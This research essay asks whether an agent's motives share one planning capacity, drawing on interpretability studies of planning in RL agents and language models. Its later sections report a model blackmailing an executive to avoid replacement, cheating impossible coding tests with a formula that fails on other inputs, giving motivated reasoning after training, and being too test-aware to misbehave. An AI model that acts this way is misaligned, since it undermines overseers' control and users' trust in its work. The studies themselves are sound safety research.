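Separate learners have some advantages of their own. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) compared simulated agents that had one learner for each bodily need with agents that had a single learner for all of them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes the separate learners as independent until the agent picks an action, when they compete.

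An earlier paper from the same project, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), describes the method in a small grid world. Each learner scores every action for its own need, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the hunger learner scores north at 6, east at 5 and south at 0, while the thirst learner scores them at 0, 5 and 6. The totals are 6, 10 and 6, so the agent goes east, which neither learner rated highest. This agent learned faster than the single learner, coped better when the environment changed and needed less of the random exploration that programmers usually have to build in. The paper suggests that this is because learners that favor different actions make the agent try more things.

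In the exchange between Turner and Ruthenis, one argument was that learning will push motives towards shared machinery because sharing is simpler. These results weaken that argument, since the agents with duplicated machinery learned faster. But both kinds of agent learned the value of each action from past outcomes, without searching ahead, so the results compare two ways of organizing something like habit. They also don't cover an agent with shared predictions and changeable weights, which is what capture would look like. Perhaps an agent with separate values and a shared model of the world would outperform both.

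### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. Good players therefore have to look ahead.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban by rewarding it for solving puzzles. They gave it no model of the rules and no procedure for searching through moves. It has three layers, which run three times before each move. It plays very well and solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before moving. This suggests planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

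In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make a prediction from a weighted sum of activations. For every square of the grid, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction, and another set predicted where the agent itself would walk. Each probe used only the 32 activations that belonged to its square. Probes trained on these activations did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board, so the network must have computed the information itself.

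Together, the guesses form a map of arrows that usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the map became more accurate as the network kept computing. In some puzzles, the network appeared to plan a direct route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans consists mostly of such examples, so it is weaker than their evidence that the network forms plans.

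The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8 percent of the walking puzzles by the long route, compared with 27.8 percent when they added random directions of the same size. For the box puzzles, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56.2 percent of the time. The network was evidently acting on the plan that the probes had decoded.

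Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on much harder puzzles. Their probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Changing the plan was harder, and edits to the box arrows altered the next push as intended in 49 percent of cases, or 82 percent if the researchers could choose whichever new direction worked best without getting the box stuck. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually made a better plan and followed it.

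In puzzles where placing the first box can block the rest, the researchers also found that a network without extra thinking time pushed that box onto its target about four steps too early, taking the nearest reward and losing its chance at the others. With six steps of thinking time, it avoided the mistake. As with the stressed smoker, this looks like a failure to suppress temptation but comes from an unfinished plan, and in the network researchers can check this. The network also gives itself more time to plan by walking in circles at the start of a puzzle, and its plan changes 60 percent faster while it does so.

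### How the plan gets built

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of how this network makes its plans. A *channel* is a grid of activations with one number for each square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels are *path channels*, each of which stands for one direction. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right.

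A plan starts as short stubs next to the boxes and the targets. Small repeated patterns of weights, called *kernels*, then lengthen the stubs one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same kernels pass back along the path, so a route that runs into a wall fades and another can replace it. If two routes leave the same square, each inhibits the other until the stronger one wins. Through this fading and competition, the network seems to compare rival plans at least partly, although in 2024 the team had said, with low confidence, that it does not.

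Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the role of the 59 path channels by erasing what they had carried over from earlier steps, which lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. They also improved the network's planning by multiplying the kernels by 1.4. This let the network keep longer routes intact and solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids.

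The network's preference for short routes complicates the idea that a planner is neutral between motives. Training penalized the network for every step, but the numbers in its path channels don't get smaller for longer routes. The network usually chooses a short route because the route's two halves meet sooner. The preference therefore comes from how the planner works, and it would also apply to any other goal pursued with the same kernels. If something similar is true of people, part of what looks like a short-sighted motive could come from the planner itself.

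This is the best evidence that training alone can produce a planner with identifiable parts. The main findings hold in four more networks that the 2025 team trained separately, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Pac-Man game and in a network of a different design. The Sokoban network shows the easier half of capture, because the same kernels extend routes from any target, wherever it is on the board. But its only kind of goal is to get boxes onto targets, so it is unknown whether training with a second motive would reuse the same kernels or produce new ones.

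### Cheese or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an older study with the opposite strengths. It examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Turner, the shard theorist, supervised the work. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right.

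Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would head for the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split. Always guessing cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, were right 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for walking distance. This is odd for an efficient route-finder, because a wall can make nearby cheese a long walk away, but it resembles how a person is tempted by the sight of food. The three distances leave much of the choice unexplained, so context influences which goal the network pursues but doesn't fully determine it.

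About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations where the cheese was. Copying these channels' activations from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases if that maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent if it was in the same place. When the researchers set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen spot, the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner drew the mouse further into the corner, and both edits worked when combined.

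They described the channels as an "internal motivational API", the kind of interface that Turner had imagined for a candy shard. But a high activation could equally represent where the cheese is, rather than a motive to reach it. Changing a man's memory of which drawer holds his cigarettes changes where he looks, but not what he wants. Most of the edits are compatible with this reading, and Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese vector often amounts to hiding the cheese from the network. If so, the edits would still show that some of the machinery for reaching cheese takes its destination from a few numbers, but not that the network uses the same machinery to reach the corner.

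Steering also worked less well the further the chosen spot was from the path to the top right, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. Either the pull of the corner persists during steering, or the network navigates best along the routes it needed in training. A general planner should navigate equally well along other routes. Nobody read a plan out of this network the way Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares, and the mouse might manage with rules for choosing the next step instead of a plan.

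### Later work on several goals

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, repeats the approach in a game with four targets. The agent has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, which open doors in that order, and then a gem. With the doors gone and each target in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

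The same channels in the network responded to all four targets in almost the same pattern, and only the overall level of activation differed. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could therefore switch the agent's target. A shift of +4.8 sent it to the green key 94 percent of the time, and a shift of −5.8 sent it to the red key 52 percent of the time. Probe results also suggested that the network processed the target before the direction of its next move. In the third layer, probes identified the current target with 99 percent accuracy but the direction with only 64 percent. In later layers, their accuracy rose slightly for the direction and fell for the target.

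A network that identifies its target before working out directions, and uses the same channels for every target, is close to what capture requires. But the keys and the gem are stages of one task, and the activation rises as the agent collects them. Raising the activation artificially may just make the network respond as if the blue key were already gone. In the thesis, setting the activations to zero in some arms of the maze kept the agent out of those arms whatever they contained, so the mechanism may select places more than goals. Most of the results come from one network at one point in its training.

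*Searching for Goals* reports a case that looks more like separate circuits. The network has about five million weights and plays Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes for the agent's current goal did no better on its activations than on the raw observations, and edits based on the probes didn't redirect the agent. Changing the weights did redirect it. The researchers trained the network further with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original network as good at the new task as the retrained one.

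On the report's interpretation, the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range planning that could be directed at a new goal. If so, the dispute between ownership and capture doesn't arise for this agent, because it has no planner to own or capture. Turner's rule about grabbing candy in the centre of one's vision would describe it well. The test can't show that the goals were already separate in the original network, since the extra training might have separated them. Language models, in which researchers have also found some planning, may be easier to redirect because they have learned about so many goals from text.

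### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have examined a network that clearly plans and also has two motives that alternate. Most of what such an experiment needs already exists. Researchers could train a Sokoban network on boards with two kinds of object, such as boxes to push onto targets and crates to push into pits. The network would be rewarded only for boxes when the board has a red border, and only for crates when the border is blue. Many boards should contain both kinds of object, so that the network has to use the border.

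The border matters because training on two goals does not by itself produce motives that switch. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape, and most of them then to reach another. They watched only behaviour. The agents kept some of their liking for the first goal's features after the second stage of training. Offered pairs of objects, they chose as if each object had a fixed score, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

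*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score A − score B)</sup>).

Giving each object a single score predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 percent of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back for testing. An agent picks an object that scores one point higher than another 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88 percent of the time. The scores put every object in a single ranking, much like the weighted sum that Ruthenis expects, so there are no separate rankings for a cue to switch between.

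After training the two-motive network, the researchers would look for path channels and kernels under the red border only, damage those weights, and test the network under both borders. Suppose it solved 90 percent of long puzzles under either border before the damage, but only 35 percent under red afterward. If its score under blue also falls to about 35 percent, the two motives share a planner. If the blue score stays at 90 percent, they have separate planners, and a score near 60 percent would mean that they share some parts. The researchers should then repeat the test in reverse, damaging the weights they found under blue.

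Damage could also impair the network's pursuit of both motives for a reason unrelated to planning, such as disrupting how it detects walls. The experiment should therefore check that the damaged network still solves puzzles that take a single push, and that damaging an equal number of other weights does much less harm, as damaging the path channels' neighbours did in 2025. The Sokoban network applies the same small kernels to every square, which probably encourages the motives to share planning machinery, so the experiment would be more convincing if it also worked in a network like the one that plays Craftax.

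Training two motives equally would make for an easy test of capture, because cravings supposedly involve less planning than far-sighted motives. A harder version would train the network on long puzzles under a red border, but under a blue border only on puzzles where a crate is within three moves of a pit. The test would then place the pit 30 moves away under the blue border. If the blue motive can use the planner trained under red, the path channels should show a route to the pit on the first attempt. If they stay empty and the network pushes the crate about at random, it has learned only reflexes under blue. A little practice on long blue puzzles would then show whether the blue motive lacked a planner or only a connection to the existing one, since learning the connection should take far less training than learning to plan did under red.

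## Language models: planning circuits and reasoning under an induced motive

A language model can plan a wedding or a fishing trip, depending on what the user asks for. This looks like one planning ability that serves whichever goal appears in the text, but it could also come from many separate circuits, each good at one narrow kind of problem.

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, a process called a *forward pass*. Planning could happen within a forward pass, where it would be visible only in the activations. It could also happen in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

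### The end of the line

A single unit inside a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by using *circuit tracing* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second network, with 30 million units, to imitate parts of the model. Only a few of these units, called *features*, are active at once, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers then traced which features had activated which others in producing a particular word. Because the tracing describes the second network, they checked the results by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

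Researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they boosted "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the chosen word 70 percent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some of its plans.

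### How planning grows with size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling something a plan. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (*forward planning*), and the same representation must also shape the words that lead up to it (*backward planning*). Predicting the later word with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which has no need to plan.

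Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" has apparently already chosen the noun. When "a" was correct, all five models wrote it more than 80 percent of the time. Only the largest did as well when "an" was correct, and the two smallest never wrote "an". In a similar task about how many dogs were left, the smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't match the verb to the answer, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

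In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing such features made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had got "an" wrong, raising these features to five times their usual strength greatly improved its performance. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which the models wrote by default. Hanna and Ameisen also froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that the planned word normally works through intermediate features that prepare for "a" or "an".

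The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so they were planning forward. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words of the original line did. Usually the model represented little about how the second line would end when it started the line, and retrieved the rhyme from the earlier text when the line was nearly finished. In a few cases it prepared a short phrase in advance, such as "in the night".

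Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities. The models' planning circuits often follow the same pattern, in which a feature for the planned word activates features that prepare for it, but the exact circuit varies between tasks. A model may learn to plan for "an" but not for a rhyme because articles are so common in its training text that getting them right improves its predictions more.

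Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more planning than this in 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. This *steering vector* changed both the rhyme and the words before it. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering towards the new rhyme during their main test, which may have hidden a modest effect of the words in between.

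The two teams agree that different tasks use different circuits. In one model, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme plan to two *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. In four couplets, changing only these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, although it planned in that task too. Models also differ in where they hold a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares three model families and finds that information about the plan appears at the line break as models get larger, but its strength differs greatly between families.

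### Early commitment in small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, studied two models, with 1 billion and 2 billion weights. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for when a model commits to an answer in its early layers and nothing in the later layers corrects it. In one test, the third line of a verse ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with it and boosted one for "around" at each position in turn. Doing this at the last position before the model's next word raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent, while doing it at any other position hardly changed the probability. Adding a contradictory feature in the last few layers, at up to twice the strength, did not reverse the choice.

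A correction from July 2026 makes this weaker evidence of planning. In these models, the change has an effect at the end of the prompt but not at the line break. "Around" is the next word at that point, and Hanna and Ameisen wouldn't count selecting the next word as planning.

Jacopin also compared rhyming with factual recall in the smaller model. Replacing the activations for the subject of a factual sentence with those for another subject changed 22.5 percent of predictions when done in the first four layers and none when done in the last four. Recall therefore showed the same early commitment as rhyming. But none of the five attention heads that recurred across the rhyming prompts was among the ten that mattered most for factual recall.

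The model has 512 attention heads, so five chosen at random would miss a given ten about 90 percent of the time. The result gives no sign that the tasks share heads, but chance could explain the separation, so it isn't evidence that training has kept them apart. Jacopin used only four rhyming prompts, and one of them relied most on the head that dominated factual recall.

### Separate circuits and written plans

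These findings count against the premise that all of an agent's motives share one planning capacity. A model with one circuit for articles and another for rhymes is like a man who has memorized the way to each of twenty shops but can't read a map. If he starts to want something that only a twenty-first shop sells, he has no general ability he can use to find it.

Models do reuse smaller tools. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9. It was also active when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and worked out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies another shared tool, a subcircuit for counting down, by having a model write sentences of a set length that end in a given word. For lengths under 11 words, the model was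 almost always exactly right. A model that could use many such tools when acting on a motive would have a good deal of planning ability, even without one unified planner.

Separate circuits for separate tasks also don't imply separate circuits for separate motives. People probably use different parts of the brain for mental arithmetic and for finding their way, but a smoker who craves a cigarette can use both to count his change and find the petrol station. Choosing articles and finding rhymes are different tasks that both serve the aim of continuing the text well. To test whether motives have separate circuits, a study would need to give a model the same task under two motives.

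Written reasoning is a better candidate for a planner that any motive could use. The model can read each step it has written before it writes the next, so it can build a long plan over many forward passes. The goal is part of the text. Plans for buying cigarettes or insulin at midnight would draw on the same knowledge of opening hours, and the model could check and revise both in the same way. Most of the work on circuits used small models, so it also provides little evidence about how well the best current models can plan in writing.

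Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and when researchers asked how, it described carrying the one. Its circuits had worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote explanations supporting it. Maar and colleagues interpret this as planning towards an answer the model has already chosen. If so, a motive could determine the answer before the model writes reasoning to justify it.

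### Training a model to prefer now or later

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether a trained preference biases a model's written reasoning. Using reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct to recommend an immediate reward over a larger delayed one, and another to recommend the delayed reward. They trained a third copy to prefer risky options, a fourth to prefer safe ones, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests.

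They then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed its training, and tested it on about 60 new questions. Copies that had received more training followed the constitution less. A larger model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and motivated reasoning became more common in all five settings. In one example, the constitution asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the immediate reward and suggested that it "may not even need it in a year".

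The copy that preferred the delayed reward also found excuses for choosing it when its constitution required the immediate one. On the ownership account, a preference for immediate rewards should change the choice without help from reasoning, but each preference produced reasoning in its favour.

One of the researchers rated 50 answers independently and came within a point of the judge on 46. But the judge could see the constitution, and its ratings closely tracked how often the model disobeyed those principles, so it may partly have been marking down reasoning for reaching the forbidden conclusion. The instructions also asked the model to give the answer it thought was right before working through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the models obeyed more, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. They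 ran each experiment only once.

Models don't seem to engage in motivated reasoning by default. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeats four studies of political reasoning with ten models and finds that, without an assigned persona, the models don't show the pattern found in humans. Perhaps they had no political motive for their reasoning to serve, whereas training had given Howe and Carroll's models a preference.

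This is still quite different from a smoker's craving. The models only had to choose between two options, which didn't test whether they could work out how to get what they preferred. Training also changed their weights permanently, so a copy that now favours immediate rewards is more like a person with new tastes than one with a temporary craving.

### Desperation on a dial

Researchers can switch an internal state of a language model on and off without retraining it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all 171 to get an *emotion vector*. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model behave more as a person with that emotion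 might, though the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

In their first experiment, the researchers changed the model's preferences by adding vectors to its activations. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers added a vector for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on a scale like the Elo ratings used for chess players, enough that an activity previously chosen half the time against another would be chosen about 77 percent of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

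In the next experiment, the model played a company's email assistant that learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final version was too aware of being tested to attempt blackmail. They added or subtracted vectors about 5 percent as large as the model's typical activations.

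| Change to the activations | Attempts at blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so not every disturbance makes it more likely. When "desperate" was increased, the model still identified in its written reasoning the one person who could stop the replacement and what he had to lose. Capture predicts this, since the model planned competently for an aim it usually didn't act on.

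The "angry" vector had a different effect. A small amount increased blackmail, but a large amount reduced the rate again, and the model gave up its leverage by telling the whole company about the affair. Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted the model's planning, which would fit Loewenstein's idea that drives impair people only when they are very strong. But the vector may have changed the model's goal. An angry person may want revenge more than he wants to keep his job, and telling everyone about the affair is an effective way to get revenge.

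The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or find a way to cheat. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" subtracted to about 70 percent with it added. In one task, the program had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. With "desperate" added, the model noticed that the test lists were evenly spaced and used a formula to sum them. Its program checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, so it would give wrong answers for many other lists.

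This comes closer to planning the means than anything in Howe and Carroll's experiment, because the model had to find the trick itself. Its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. But the model cheated on this task 30 percent of the time without steering, so the vector probably made it more willing to cheat but no better at it. Testing the model on solvable problems with different strengths of the "desperate" vector would show whether the state also made it worse at programming.

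Desperation is an odd substitute for a craving because it has no object of its own. In the email scenario the aim was to avoid replacement, and in the programming tasks it was to pass the tests. The desperation vector may have strengthened whatever aim the situation suggested, or made the model represent the situation as more urgent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works in the expected direction in nine much smaller models, so researchers could study this question without access to Anthropic's systems.

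### When the instructions change

A more direct test of capture would switch a model's goal and check whether it pursues the new goal as effectively as the old one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to minimize emissions first and then to maximize profit. Newer models consistently recognized when the goal had changed, but most did not stick to the current goal perfectly in either phase. When the researchers reversed the goal, GPT and Gemini models adapted much better than Qwen and Claude models.

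These scores measure how consistently an agent follows its assigned goal more than how well it plans. Suppose an agent can achieve 90 percent of the best possible result for either profit or emissions. After its goal is switched to profit, it makes 70 percent of its decisions for profit and the rest for emissions, and the decisions for emissions earn nothing. It will reach only 63 percent of the best possible profit, although it plans equally well for both goals. To measure planning ability, researchers would have to judge each decision by the goal it served.

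Changing a model's persona can greatly affect its competence. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) compared how models reasoned when they adopted different personas. Scores were on average 33 percent lower with a physically disabled persona than with an able-bodied one. The models seem to have drawn on a prejudice about how a disabled person would perform and then performed that way, so the result does not show that each persona has its own reasoning circuits.

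The same problem affects the emotion vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues think the model mostly learned from human writing. In stories, desperate characters scheme and furious ones blurt things out. A model that does the same under steering may only have learned what people believe about emotions, in which case its behavior isn't independent evidence about how strong drives affect planning.

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) describes a useful design for such tests. The researchers give a model one personality, let a conversation develop, and then instruct it to adopt another. They test the model's reasoning after the switch, using a model with no assigned personality as a baseline. Replacing the two personalities with two goals would make the design a much more direct test of capture.

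### A fairer comparison with craving

Instructions and steering vectors can count as motives in the broad sense, since they can change which outcomes a model favours. One could still object that they are unlike a smoker's craving, which he doesn't experience as an order from someone else. His craving usually grows while he goes without, conflicts with other things he wants, and fades once he has smoked. A model that maximizes profit on request may have only one standing motive, to follow instructions, and its planning may serve that motive throughout.

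Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so they don't last the way a craving does either. But the model could repeatedly revive the same state by looking back at earlier text, which might affect its behaviour in much the same way as a lasting state would. Researchers could therefore keep a drive active by keeping its cue in the model's context.

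For a fairer test, researchers could adapt the proposed Sokoban experiment with coloured borders to a language model, using reinforcement learning to give it two alternating motives. The model would play a text adventure that lasts a week of game time. While the lamp in the hall is green, it would earn reward only for being healthy at the end of the week. While the lamp is blue, it would earn reward only for eating cake within the next ten moves, and the reward would grow the longer it had gone without cake. The instructions would not mention either goal. A lamp is a better cue than hunger or desperation because the model has few stories about blue lamps to imitate.

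After training, the researchers would put the cake, under the blue lamp, behind obstacles the model hadn't met before, so that reaching it took eight moves. Under the green lamp, they would put a medicine behind equally difficult obstacles. They would also set a few unrelated puzzles under each lamp, with a separate reward for solving them. If the model gets both the medicine and the cake about 80 percent of the time, the short-horizon motive can use planning as well as the far-sighted one. If it gets the medicine 80 percent of the time but the cake only 30 percent, and solves the unrelated puzzles as well as ever, the short-horizon motive has poor access to planning, as ownership predicts, or uses a weaker circuit of its own. If the model also does worse at the puzzles, and worse still when the cake is worth more, that would suggest suppression.
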